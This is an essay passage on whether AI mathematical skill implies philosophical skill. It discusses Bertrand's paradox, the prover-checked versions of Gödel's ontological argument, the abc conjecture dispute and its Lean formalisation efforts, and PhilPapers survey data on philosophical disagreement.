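- If no two of a list of events can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities, even if the list is infinite.

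Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had meanwhile used wagers to explain why a person's degrees of belief should obey such rules. Suppose you would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains tomorrow, and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. Someone can sell you both tickets for £1.10, and you will lose 10p whatever the weather. To prevent this, your two prices must add up to £1. De Finetti did not accept the third rule for infinite lists, because it forbids a lottery in which every whole number has the same chance of winning. Those chances would add up to 0 if each were 0 and to infinity if each were any larger, but the rules require a total of 1.

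The axioms let you calculate some probabilities from others, but they don't give you the ones you start with. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a problem that shows this. If you draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and then draw a chord of the circle at random, what is the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle?

You could choose two random points on the circle and join them. You can then turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if the second point is on the arc opposite the first, so the answer is 1/3.

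You could instead choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius. The sides of the triangle are half a radius from the centre, so the chord is longer than a side if your point is in the inner half of the radius, which has probability 1/2.

Or you could choose a random point inside the circle and draw the chord whose midpoint is that point. The chord is longer if the point falls inside the concentric circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so this time the answer is 1/4.

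All three calculations obey Kolmogorov's axioms. The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that Bertrand's problem still has a right answer. If someone throws straws at a circle from a distance, the result shouldn't depend on the exact size or position of the circle, and only the second method meets this condition. That is a good reason to choose 1/2 for straws, but it relies on a premise about which differences don't matter, and this premise doesn't follow from the axioms. Philosophers still disagree about how to choose such premises when no such physical process is involved, for instance when deciding how probable a scientific theory was before anyone had tested it.

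Philosophers also still disagree about what probabilities are. If they are frequencies, it makes no sense to ask how probable the Riemann hypothesis was in 2025, because the hypothesis is not an event that happens in some proportion of cases. If they are degrees of belief, the axioms as usually applied assign probability 1 to anything true in every possible situation, including all mathematical truths. A mathematician who was 95% sure of the hypothesis was being sensible, but standard probability theory does not allow that degree of belief.

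### Whether the questions that can leave have already left

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI and ethics, roughly defines philosophy as the problems that remain after those people can study formally, by known methods, have moved to their own fields. Wei Dai mostly agrees, but says a problem leaves philosophy once people have usable methods for it that they explicitly understand, formal or not. If they are right, the questions suited to a mathematical AI system may already have left philosophy.

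More philosophical questions could still become mathematical. In 1930 the question of what people can work out by following rules was still part of philosophy. Claude Shannon turned part of the question of what information is into mathematics in 1948. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow did the same for part of the question of what makes a voting system fair, by proving that no way of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. It would be surprising if the last such question had become mathematical just before AI systems became good at proving theorems.

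AI systems could also make it much easier to try turning philosophical questions into mathematical ones. A system could define "cause" or "explanation" in hundreds of ways and prove which definitions are equivalent. If definitions with very different starting points proved equivalent, as Church's and Turing's did, philosophers would have a reason to take them seriously, though a weaker one than in 1936. Post and Turing worked independently, whereas hundreds of definitions from one model would all come from the same training, so Kreisel's worry about a shared error would be much more serious.

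Whether a mathematical definition could settle a philosophical question would depend on the question. Logicians in the 1930s agreed that long multiplication follows rules and that having a hunch doesn't, so Turing had clear cases for his definition to match. People had conflicting intuitions about infinity, but mathematicians could choose the definition that led to the best theorems. Free will lacks both advantages. Philosophers disagree about the central case, which is whether someone can act freely if earlier events determined everything they would do. A definition that allows this will look wrong to those who think it impossible, however many theorems follow from it.

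There is no documented example of an AI system turning a philosophical question into a mathematical one. If a system did so, for example by proposing a new definition that mathematicians adopted, that would be better evidence of philosophical ability than proving a conjecture that people had already stated. But it would mainly show that the system could analyse concepts whose clear cases people agree on, so it would be weaker evidence that the system could make progress on free will.

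Researchers could test for this ability by training a model only on texts written before 1936 and asking it what a systematic method is. If the model proposed examining what a clerk does with pencil and paper, it would have reproduced the most important part of Turing's work. This test wouldn't work on today's leading models, because their training data includes Turing's answer.

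## Gödel as mathematician and as philosopher

Kurt Gödel proved one of the most famous theorems of the twentieth century and also tried to prove that God exists. He used the same method both times, stating axioms and definitions and deriving consequences from them. Nearly everyone who understands the theorem accepts it, but few people accept the argument for God. Since the man and the method were the same, the difference in acceptance probably comes mostly from the subjects.

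### The incompleteness theorem

Gödel's 1931 theorem, in its modern form, applies to any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for basic arithmetic and that a program could list. Some statement about whole numbers can then be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, which turned claims about proofs into claims about numbers. He could then construct an arithmetical statement, S, that is true exactly when S has no proof from the axioms. If the axioms are true, they prove only truths. If they proved S, it would be true and so would have no proof, a contradiction. S therefore has no proof, which makes it true, and true axioms can't disprove a true statement. Mathematicians had accepted the theorem for decades before Natarajan Shankar checked it by computer in 1986.

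### The argument for God's existence

In the eleventh century Anselm argued that the greatest conceivable being must exist, because it would be less great if it didn't. Leibniz thought such arguments also had to show that God is possible, and Gödel tried to show this. Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller (2026), in *On the Maximality of Positive Properties and Modal Collapse*, describe Leibniz's influence on Gödel's argument as strong.

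Gödel worked on his ontological argument for decades. In 1970 he showed a sketch to the logician Dana Scott, whom he had asked in confidence to preserve some papers in case he died. Scott soon presented a slightly different version in a seminar without permission, which still embarrasses him (Benzmüller and Scott 2025, *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*).

The argument is about possible worlds, which are ways things could have been. Something is necessary if it is true in every possible world, and possible if it is true in at least one. The only undefined term is "positive", which describes properties. A being is God-like if it has every positive property. An essence of a thing is a property that it has and that necessarily implies all its other properties. A thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, every possible world contains something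 with that essence. Scott's version has five axioms:

1. For any property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
2. If a positive property necessarily implies another property, that property is positive too.
3. Being God-like is positive.
4. Positive properties are necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

The proof begins by showing that a God-like being is possible. Suppose there were a positive property that nothing could have. Then anything with the property would trivially also lack it, because there could be no such thing. By axiom 2 the negation of the property would be positive, which contradicts axiom 1. So for every positive property, something could have it. Being God-like is positive, so there could be a God-like being.

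Next, suppose a God-like being has some property, such as wisdom. Wisdom must be positive, since otherwise its negation would be positive and the being would have that instead. By axiom 4 wisdom is positive in every world, so any God-like being in any world is wise. The same reasoning works for every property the being has, which means that being God-like is one of its essences.

By axiom 5, a God-like being also has necessary existence. So if any possible world contains a God-like being, every possible world does. We already know that some possible world contains one, so ours does too.

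### What the computers found

Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo translated Scott's version into a formal language in 2013. Automated provers found proofs of the theorems, and another program confirmed that the axioms are consistent by finding a universe that satisfies them, with one possible world and one God-like being. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo (2013) also found in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence* that the argument needs only a weak logic of necessity. The main requirement is that if one world is possible from the standpoint of a second, the second is possible from the standpoint of the first.

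The axioms in Gödel's own manuscript, by contrast, contradict each other. The manuscript defines an essence of a thing as a property that necessarily implies all of the thing's properties, but doesn't require the thing to have the essence itself. Nothing could have the property of not being identical to itself, so that property trivially implies every property and counts as an essence of everything. A thing could then have necessary existence only if every possible world contained something that isn't identical to itself. That is impossible, so nothing could have necessary existence. But Gödel's axioms make necessary existence a positive property, and they imply that for every positive property, something could have it.

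People had discussed Gödel's ontological argument since the early 1970s without noticing that his axioms were inconsistent. A theorem prover called Leo-II found the contradiction in 2013, and people took a long time to understand its output, as Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*. The philosopher Robert Adams had seen that an impossible property would count as an essence of everything and that this had unwelcome results, but he didn't point out that the axioms were inconsistent. Scott had unknowingly avoided the problem because he thought it natural to require that a thing have any property that counts as its essence. Gödel's earlier notes include this condition, so he may have forgotten it.

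The provers also confirmed a problem in Scott's version that the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had already found. Suppose it is raining. Then a God-like being has the property of being such that it is raining. Being God-like necessarily implies all of that being's properties, so in any world with a God-like being, it is raining. Every world has one, so it is raining in every world. The same reasoning applies to any truth, so everything true is necessarily true, a result philosophers call modal collapse.

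Benzmüller and Scott think Gödel may have welcomed this result, but most philosophers who have tried to improve the argument wanted to avoid it. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta 2019) describes two attempts. C. Anthony Anderson kept only half of axiom 1, so that a property and its negation can both fail to be positive, and changed the definitions to make the argument valid again. His version allows several God-like beings that differ only in neutral properties. Melvin Fitting allowed a property to be positive only if the same things have it in every world. Under this rule, honesty could be positive only if no honest person could have been dishonest. Computers have confirmed that both versions are valid and avoid the collapse, but this doesn't show whether the changes are reasonable.

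### What a checker leaves open

Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo wrote in 2013 that critical discussion of the concepts, definitions and axioms "remains a human responsibility". An evil counterpart of Gödel's argument shows why. In their repaired form, Gödel's axioms imply that no being has all the properties that aren't positive. But replacing "positive" with "negative" throughout the axioms gives an equally valid proof that a being with every negative property necessarily exists. Benzmüller and Scott note that this being has exactly the same formal properties as the God-like one. So whether the argument is about God depends on what "positive" means, which no prover can check.

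A valid argument still limits what you can reasonably believe. If you are 90% sure of each of Scott's five axioms, the chance that at least one is false is at most 5 × 10% = 50%, so you should be at least 50% sure that a God-like being exists. But the axioms also imply modal collapse, which means that nothing could have been otherwise. If you are 95% sure that some things could have been otherwise, you can be at most 5% sure that all five axioms are true. Most people are more confident that today's weather could have been different than of any claim about positive properties, so for them the computer's proof of modal collapse is a good reason to reject an axiom.

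They could also reject the translation. The proof of modal collapse treats "being such that it is raining" as a property of God, and some philosophers blame the collapse on logics that count so many things as properties. A prover can work out what follows from either view, but it can't determine which one captures what we mean by a property.

Gödel's manuscript has an axiom that the conjunction of two positive properties is positive, and a footnote extends this to any number of properties. Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, shows that if "any number" includes zero and one, the possibility of a God-like being follows from this axiom and axiom 1 alone. The conjunction of no properties sets no conditions, so everything has it. Gödel probably wasn't thinking of this case, and the proof from these two axioms fails if the conjunction must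 include at least one property.

Claude helped Benzmüller move this work to Lean. It wrote proofs for the Lean version, and a program confirmed that all 548 statements it compared matched the originals. Lean also lists the axioms each proof uses, which makes it easy to see what someone who rejects an axiom would have to give up. Benzmüller says none of his claims depends on Claude's reliability, because the statements came from earlier work and Lean checked the proofs. Claude's help with this philosophical argument was impressive, but it was closer to mathematics than to deciding whether the axioms are true.

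### Computational metaphysics and Pensatura

Gödel's argument is one of several that philosophers have studied in this way. Fitelson and Zalta (2006), in *Steps Toward a Computational Metaphysics*, used a prover on Edward Zalta's theory of abstract objects. In this theory, an abstract object can "encode" a property without having it. Sherlock Holmes, for example, encodes being a detective but is not one. Kirchner and colleagues report that Fitelson and Zalta's work uncovered an error in a supposed theorem about Plato's Forms, whose proof an earlier paper had left as an exercise. Later, Paul Oppenheimer and Zalta used the same prover on their reconstruction of Anselm's argument and found that the conclusion follows from just one of its three premises.

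Daniel Kirchner found a more serious problem in Zalta's theory. It concerns an object that encodes only the property of being "odd", where an object is odd if it encodes some property it doesn't have. If this object is odd, it lacks a property it encodes, and since it encodes only oddness, it isn't odd. But if it isn't odd, it encodes a property it lacks, so it is odd. Zalta had tried to prevent this by banning certain expressions, but Kirchner's computer studies showed that the paradox could still be derived using descriptions, which are phrases of the form "the object that …". The theory now allows some expressions for properties to refer to nothing. So computers can help philosophers improve a theory as well as check it, at least when someone has already written it as a set of axioms.

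Clay and Ontiveros, who are building Pensatura, want to do this for philosophy in general. In 2023 they thought tools that formalise philosophical arguments and tools that reason through them were too speculative to count on within a decade, and in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI* they said only that such tools had a good chance of existing by 2100. By November 2026 their prototype included both kinds. According to Clay, it splits work on a question into AI tasks that look for sources, develop arguments and raise objections. It records each argument's premises and, separately, a claim about how they support the conclusion, so that people can object to either. It also keeps rival interpretations of a text and can assign probabilities.

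This is a sensible design for an argument like Gödel's. Pensatura could use Lean to check the derivation, list objections to axiom 5 and record the dispute about what counts as a property. But it would still have to assess how good the objections are. Clay says the system already uses about 2 billion tokens, or word fragments, a day. At three-quarters of a word per token, that equals 15,000 books of 100,000 words. Nobody could read it all, so people would depend heavily on the system's assessments. Clay is asking philosophers to help work out what would count as success, which for a given theorem is a proof that Lean can verify. Justin Weinberg, who published Clay's post, doubts that philosophy is mainly about producing answers.

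Strohmaier gives a good reason to expect such systems to be useful even if they aren't very original. Questions in one area of philosophy often depend on answers in another. Whether the future already exists, for example, may depend on how tensed sentences get their meaning and what relativity implies about time. AI agents could formalise many published theories, look for conflicts between them and construct counterexamples on a scale no person could manage. If a logician as great as Gödel could write down inconsistent axioms in his manuscript, and his readers could miss the problem for about forty years, less careful philosophers have probably made many similar mistakes that these agents could find.

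In the areas Strohmaier finds most promising, such as decision theory and axiomatic metaphysics, philosophers already state many of their assumptions exactly. For example, a computer can often be used to check whether a rule for making choices would ever lead someone to pay to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, ending up with A again and less money. In other areas, Strohmaier hopes AI will help identify which positions people could hold consistently after considering thousands of arguments. That would be progress, but several incompatible positions might remain.

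### Philosophers who were mathematicians

This suggests that the fields differ in what a proof can achieve, but the same people might still be good at both. Many famous philosophers were also mathematicians. René Descartes helped introduce coordinates into geometry in 1637 and published his *Meditations*, on what we can know for certain, in 1641. Leibniz invented calculus independently of Newton and hoped philosophers would one day settle disputes by calculating. Edmund Husserl wrote his doctoral thesis on the calculus of variations before he founded phenomenology, the study of how things appear in experience.

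Several later figures also contributed to both fields. Gottlob Frege, who taught mathematics, created much of modern logic and distinguished what a word refers to from how it presents that thing. Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in Frege's system and wrote a famous analysis of phrases like "the present King of France". Hilary Putnam contributed to the 1970 theorem about whole-number solutions of equations and used an imaginary planet to argue that meanings aren't just in the head. Saul Kripke published a theorem about the logic of necessity when he was 18 and later transformed the philosophy of names. The programs that checked Gödel's argument represent possible worlds using a method Kripke developed.

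Frege, Russell and Kripke are weaker evidence than they seem, because they did much of their best work in logic, which belongs to both fields. Counting them as successes in each partly counts the same achievement twice. Descartes and Husserl are better examples, because much of their most important philosophy uses no mathematics.

Many great philosophers did no notable mathematics, including Confucius, David Hume, Friedrich Nietzsche and Elizabeth Anscombe. Parfit studied history. Thomas Hobbes, one of the greatest political philosophers, was a bad mathematician. In 1655 he claimed to have constructed a square with the same area as a given circle using only ruler and compass, which is impossible. He spent more than twenty years defending this and similar claims against the mathematician John Wallis.

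Mathematicians can be bad at philosophy too. Jean d'Alembert, himself a mathematician, thought Euler was worse at metaphysics than a schoolboy. L. E. J. Brouwer, who proved some of the basic theorems of topology, published a gloomy book on mysticism in 1905 that few philosophers now read. But these judgements are less secure than the one about Hobbes, whose claim to have squared the circle nobody takes seriously. Kant took Euler's essay on space and time seriously, and Brouwer's later philosophy of mathematics is still influential.

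Lists like these can't show how closely the talents are related. Suppose that 10% of 10,000 scholars are gifted at mathematics and 10% are gifted at philosophy, and that the two gifts are unrelated. Then 100 people will have both, which is enough for an impressive list. To find a connection, you would have to compare the proportion of gifted philosophers among gifted mathematicians with the proportion among everyone else. In this example, both proportions are 10% (100 out of 1,000 and 900 out of 9,000).

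Looking only at famous people can also hide a real connection or create a false one. Suppose we remember only the 1,900 scholars who were gifted in mathematics, philosophy or both. Of the gifted mathematicians, 10% were gifted philosophers, while all the others were, because they would otherwise have been forgotten. Mathematical talent would then seem to make people worse at philosophy, even though it made no difference. It also matters who had the chance to try both subjects. Educated Europeans in Descartes's time often studied mathematics and philosophy together, whereas most academics now specialise in one of them by their early twenties.

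### Test scores and gifted children

Tests avoid some of these problems because they measure people who never became famous. The Graduate Record Examination, which many American graduate schools have used for admissions, had separate verbal and quantitative scores from 200 to 800 in the early 2000s. The average scores for people planning to study four subjects were roughly:

| Intended subject | Verbal | Quantitative |
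|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 589 | 636 |
| Mathematics | 502 | 733 |
| English | 559 | 552 |
| History | 543 | 556 |

The future philosophers scored about 80 points higher on the quantitative section than the future students of English and history, which suggests that philosophy attracts people with some mathematical ability. But they scored almost 100 points lower than the future mathematicians. The verbal scores exaggerate the philosophers' lead over the mathematicians, because many mathematics applicants took the test in a second language. The test also covers only school mathematics and contains no philosophy.

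Within large groups, people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Mathematical and verbal scores on the SAT, an American university admission test, have a correlation of about 0.7, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. If someone's mathematical score is two standard deviations above average, which puts them in about the top 2%, the best guess for their verbal score is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 standard deviations above average, or about the top 8%. Many people will score much higher or lower than this guess, and verbal scores are only a rough guide to philosophical ability.

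The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971, followed very able children into adulthood. Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported in 2007 on 2,409 people who had taken the SAT by the age of 13 and were in the top 1% for ability. More than 25 years later, those with higher total scores had generally achieved more. Even among people who were very good at both mathematics and verbal reasoning, the difference between the two scores helped predict what they had achieved. A child who scored 650 in mathematics and 450 in the verbal section was more likely to earn patents or work in science, while a child with the reverse scores was more likely to publish a novel or teach humanities at a university. The humanities include many subjects besides philosophy, though, and these adults had also chosen careers they enjoyed.

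None of this shows that learning mathematics makes people better at anything else. In 1924 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported a study of whether school subjects like geometry and Latin improved general reasoning. He tested more than 8,000 American pupils at the beginning and end of a year. Their choice of subjects made little difference to how much they improved, while pupils who started with high scores improved more whatever they studied. He concluded that these subjects seemed to produce good thinkers mainly because pupils who already reasoned well chose them.

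Later evidence is slightly more encouraging. Nina Attridge and Matthew Inglis compared English students aged 16 to 18 who were taking advanced courses in mathematics or English literature. Over a year, the mathematics students became less likely to read "if" as "if and only if", which would help them avoid some bad arguments in philosophy. But this is a narrow skill, and the students chose their own courses, so studying mathematics may not have caused the change.

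### Why AI systems may differ from people

The correlation among people probably has several causes, including genes, health, education and motivation, which affect many abilities at once. AI systems don't vary in the same ways, although their scores on different tests are correlated too. Developers decide how much of each kind of training a system gets, and they can give it far more mathematical practice than any person could do in a lifetime, with no extra practice in philosophy.

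A person who can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head is probably good at other mathematics too, but a calculator can do only arithmetic. Language models are much more general than calculators, and they learn from a huge amount of human writing, including philosophy, before developers train them on mathematical problems. The human evidence therefore makes the general-reasoning hypothesis more plausible, but we can't tell from it how much of a model's mathematical success comes from practice with checkable answers.

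## The abc dispute and the PhilPapers survey: how each field reaches agreement

Mathematicians nearly always come to agree about whether a proof is correct, while philosophers have argued about free will for more than two thousand years. Mathematicians have disagreed since 2012 about whether Shinichi Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, has proved the abc conjecture, and this exception makes it easier to see how they usually reach agreement.

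### The claimed proof of the abc conjecture

The abc conjecture is about positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. It compares c with r, the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually r is much larger than c. For 4 + 11 = 15, for example, r is 2 × 11 × 3 × 5 = 330. Occasionally it is smaller, as in 3 + 125 = 128, where r is 3 × 5 × 2 = 30. According to the conjecture, c can exceed r^1.1 in only finitely many cases, and the same is true for any other power above 1.

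This would have powerful consequences, including a short proof of most of Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, where n is at least 4 and the numbers have no common factor. The primes that divide aⁿ are the ones that divide a, and likewise for b and c, so r is at most a × b × c, which is less than c³. Then r^1.1 is less than c^3.3, which is less than cⁿ. Every such solution would therefore be an exception to the rule, so there could be only finitely many.

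Mochizuki released four papers in August 2012 on what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). *Project LANA Interim Report on IUT Theory* (2026), by a group trying to check part of the theory in Lean, describes how outside experts struggled even to find the key steps. The four papers were very long, used a lot of new terminology and relied on years of Mochizuki's earlier work. Many number theorists tried to learn the theory together at a 2015 Oxford workshop, but the workshop produced no breakthrough.

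The overall strategy is simple. Each triple a + b = c gives rise to a curve with a height, h, which is large when c is large. Suppose you could show that, for some whole number N of at least 2,

N × h ≤ h + C

where C is an allowance for error that depends mainly on the primes dividing a, b and c. Then h can be at most C ÷ (N − 1), which limits c in the way the conjecture requires.

To get this inequality, Mochizuki takes two copies of ordinary arithmetic and links them by raising numbers to a power, which preserves multiplication but not addition. For example, (3 × 5)² equals 3² × 5², but (3 + 5)² is 64 and 3² + 5² is 34. Each copy therefore has to keep its own addition, and Mochizuki has to compare sizes without confusing the two. He claims to do this in Corollary 3.12 of the third paper.

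In March 2018 Peter Scholze, who won a Fields Medal that year, and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing this step with Mochizuki. They concluded that the proof fails there and that small changes would not save it. They drew a diagram of the copies of the number line that they thought the argument used, and followed a quantity around it by two routes. One route left the quantity unchanged, while the other multiplied it by the average of the squares 1, 4, 9 and so on up to some limit. For the first ten squares, that average is 38.5. Making the routes agree would mean allowing for a factor of that size in the inequality, which would make it useless. An inequality like 2h ≤ 2h + C puts no limit on h, because it is true however large h is.

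Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had treated objects as identical when the theory has to keep them apart. In *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)* (2018), he also complained that they had raised vague doubts without proving any of their negative claims. *Scholze and Stix on the Mochizuki Proof*, a post on the blog of the Columbia mathematical physicist Peter Woit, describes another defence, Ivan Fesenko's argument that people should ignore the sceptical experts because they had not spent two years studying the theory. If critics have to study the theory for that long, very few people can check the proof.

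The papers appeared in 2021 in a journal published by Mochizuki's own institute. He was the journal's chief editor but took no part in the decision to publish them. Publication changed few minds. Kirti Joshi (2025) takes a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*. He argues that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete because Mochizuki never properly showed that the many different versions of arithmetic he compares exist. Joshi also thinks Scholze and Stix were wrong to conclude that these versions can't exist. He says his own work fills the gap, but the dispute continues.

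### Where the attempts to formalise it stand

The LANA Project was a promising way to settle the matter. Two of its leaders, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, had led the formalisation of a difficult theorem of Scholze's. Another member, Yuichiro Hoshi, is a colleague of Mochizuki's and an expert on the theory. The group met for week-long discussions in 2025 and 2026 and kept getting stuck at the same place, which its members call "the wall".

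The group can now identify the exact step where it is stuck. The argument constructs a correspondence between two copies of the number line in two different ways, and the inequality follows if the two constructions can be made to give the same result. In July 2026 the group reported that it had no proof that they can. Many members, though not all, think the original paper contains no proof that anyone could formalise, and the group has given no verdict on the theory. In comments collected in the ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026), Hoshi said that he had spent more than a year explaining the logic and regretted that many of his colleagues still could not get past this step. Hostility or lack of effort probably doesn't explain their difficulty.

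The LANA members also think Scholze and Stix's diagram does not refute the proof. They agree that its two routes give different answers, but say Mochizuki's inequality compares two calculations on the same side of the link and does not depend on the diagram. Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, concluded that the journal had published "a proof with a gap" and that refereeing had failed. When a reader objected that LANA's diagnosis differed from Scholze and Stix's, Woit answered that the gap was in the same place. That seems fair, since eight years later nobody has convinced the other experts that the step works, even if Scholze and Stix may have been wrong about why it can't.

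Mochizuki has begun his own formalisation. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) divides the work into five stages and places his group early in the first, which covers the disputed step. He thinks the logic of the theory is simple, so he values Lean more for recording it in a form nobody can misread than for checking it. His group has written an outline of the last part of the argument, but the LANA members found that the version they discussed with him still contained many "black boxes", or parts nobody had filled in, so it did not get them past the point where they were stuck.

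### How mathematicians usually settle things

Mathematicians normally agree about an error once someone points it out, as they did with Fermat's Last Theorem. Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, recalls that the proof Andrew Wiles submitted in 1993 contained an error. A referee asked about one step, Wiles found that he could not justify it, and he and his former student Richard Taylor spent about a year finding a way around it. Wiles and his critics had the same standard for what counted as a proof, so nobody needed to argue about whether the faulty step mattered.

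Counterexamples can work even faster. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) gives the formula that Claude found in July to refute the Jacobian conjecture. It turns any three numbers x, y and z into three new ones:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Starting with either (0, 0, −1/4) or (1, −3/2, 13/2) gives (−1/4, 0, 0). The conjecture implies that a formula exists to reverse this, but none can, because it would have to send one point back to two places. Several mathematicians checked the example independently, and its opponents had no argument left.

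Formalisation is a last resort when an argument is too long or complicated for people to check, as with the Riemann proof. Xena mentions that Lean itself had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept a false statement, but programmers can repair such a flaw and rerun the proofs. Formalisation can't help if nobody can write the argument down in enough detail, which is the present difficulty with Corollary 3.12.

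Topaz says that when a theory is vast and contested, reasonable mathematicians who read it carefully can reach very different conclusions. Kedlaya, also a member of the group, says that checking complicated proofs relies on "a fragile web of trust". So mathematicians agree because checking usually takes little enough effort that people who don't trust one another can do it, not simply because their subject is a priori. Even in the abc dispute, everyone knows it would help to have either a detailed proof that the two constructions match or a proof that they can't.

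Mathematicians also disagree about the foundations of their subject. For example, they disagree about a proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. The proof considers √2 to the power √2. If this number is rational, the claim is true. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives √2 to the power 2, which is 2, so the claim is also true. Most mathematicians accept this proof, but Brouwer and his followers would reject it because it does not establish which case holds. Both sides still agree on which rule of logic the proof uses, and Brouwer's followers can look for a proof that avoids the rule.

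Proof assistants differ in their foundations too. *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (Hariharan, 2026) lists Mizar, which is based on set theory; Isabelle, which uses a simple theory of types; and Rocq, which uses a richer one. Among the formalised theorems Hales lists, the four-colour theorem was first checked in Rocq, the Kepler conjecture in Isabelle and a similar system, and Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The choice of foundations leads almost nobody to doubt any of them. Philosophers find it much harder to set aside their deepest disagreements, because those disagreements are often what they are working on.

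### What philosophers believe

David Bourget and David Chalmers have measured how much philosophers disagree. For the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, they invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) answered at least some of its 100 questions. An earlier survey, in 2009, had 30 questions and went to 1,972 people at 99 leading departments, of whom 931 (47%) replied. The table gives the percentage who accepted or leaned towards each view.

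| View | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| There is an external world and we can know about it | 81.6 | 79.5 |
| God does not exist | 72.8 | 66.9 |
| Free will is compatible with determinism | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| The mind is physical | 56.5 | 51.9 |
| There are objective moral facts | 56.4 | 62.1 |
| Abstract objects, such as numbers, exist | 39.3 | 38.4 |

A fifth of respondents to the PhilPapers survey did not choose the most popular answer even on whether we can know about an external world. In ethics, 37% favoured theories based on virtue, 32% theories based on duty and 31% theories based on consequences, and some chose more than one.

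Answers changed little over eleven years, and not always towards agreement. The majority for objective moral facts grew, while the majorities for atheism and for the view that the mind is physical shrank. Some of these changes may not reflect anyone changing their mind, because the 2020 survey covered many more departments and let people endorse several answers. Those who replied may also differ from the three-quarters who did not. But only a very large bias could hide a consensus on free will or ethics.

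Philosophers are almost evenly divided about whether numbers exist, but mathematicians can prove theorems about numbers without settling whether they exist. A philosopher who wants to know whether people deserve blame can't so easily ignore the disagreement about free will.

### Chalmers on convergence, and his critics

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015), Chalmers used the 2009 results to argue that philosophers have not converged on the truth about the big questions of their subject, such as whether there is a god, how the mind is related to the body and what the basic principles of morality are. He reasoned that if philosophers had all been approaching the truth, they would have come to agree on the answers, and they have not. He contrasted this with the 23 problems that David Hilbert set mathematicians in 1900, about ten of which they have since solved to nearly everyone's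 satisfaction.

The second step is hard to deny, since people with incompatible views can't all be right. Some philosophers may have found the truth, but if so, the others have not come to agree with them.

Chalmers thinks philosophers keep disagreeing because an argument for an important conclusion nearly always has a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much. A mathematician who wants to reject a theorem has to find a mistake in the proof or give up an axiom that almost everyone uses, whereas a philosopher who dislikes a conclusion can often deny a premise that many colleagues also doubt. Arguing therefore makes the disagreement more sophisticated without ending it.

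Mathematicians and computer scientists sometimes move toward agreement without a proof. William Gasarch polled researchers about P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The proportion who thought the answer was no rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. The polls were small and informal, but they suggest that years of failed attempts and partial results can bring experts closer to agreement, which long argument about free will has not done.

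Other philosophers are more optimistic than Chalmers. One reply is that philosophers agree about which theories have failed. The logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s said that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or can be tested by observation. Their own principle seems to meet neither condition, and after decades of failed attempts to repair it, almost nobody defends it. This is progress, though many other theories of meaning remain.

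Philosophers also agree about what follows from what. Peter van Inwagen argued that if earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything you do, you have no choice about any of it, because you have no choice about the past or the laws. His argument relied on a general rule about when people have no choice about something. In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that the rule implies something false. Suppose that nobody tosses a coin, although you could have. You have no choice about the fact that it doesn't land heads, since you couldn't have made it land heads, and the same is true of tails. The rule then implies that you have no choice about the fact that it lands neither heads nor tails. But you do have a choice about that, because if you had tossed the coin, it would have landed one way or the other.

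Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and changed his argument, much as Wiles repaired his proof after the referee's question. Mathematicians accepted the repaired proof, but van Inwagen still thinks free will is incompatible with determinism, and most philosophers still disagree with him.

Daniel Stoljar's *Philosophical Progress* (2017) adds that people confuse a topic with the questions asked about it. He argues that philosophers have solved many earlier questions about the mind and then asked new ones on the same topic, so they look stuck. Some settled questions also now belong to other fields, as the reader on Leiter Reports pointed out. Both points suggest that philosophy has a better record than the survey shows, since Bourget and Chalmers asked about matters still in dispute. But these points do little to improve its record for the questions on Chalmers's list, which philosophers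 already recognised as important centuries ago.

An AI system could therefore do a lot of philosophy that philosophers would accept, such as finding counterexamples like the one about the coin or showing that a theory undermines itself. Skill at mathematics might help, because this work is largely a matter of working out what follows from a set of assumptions. But if the system claimed that free will is incompatible with determinism, about 59% of philosophers would initially disagree, and no procedure exists that would show them they were wrong.

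### When AI systems agree with one another

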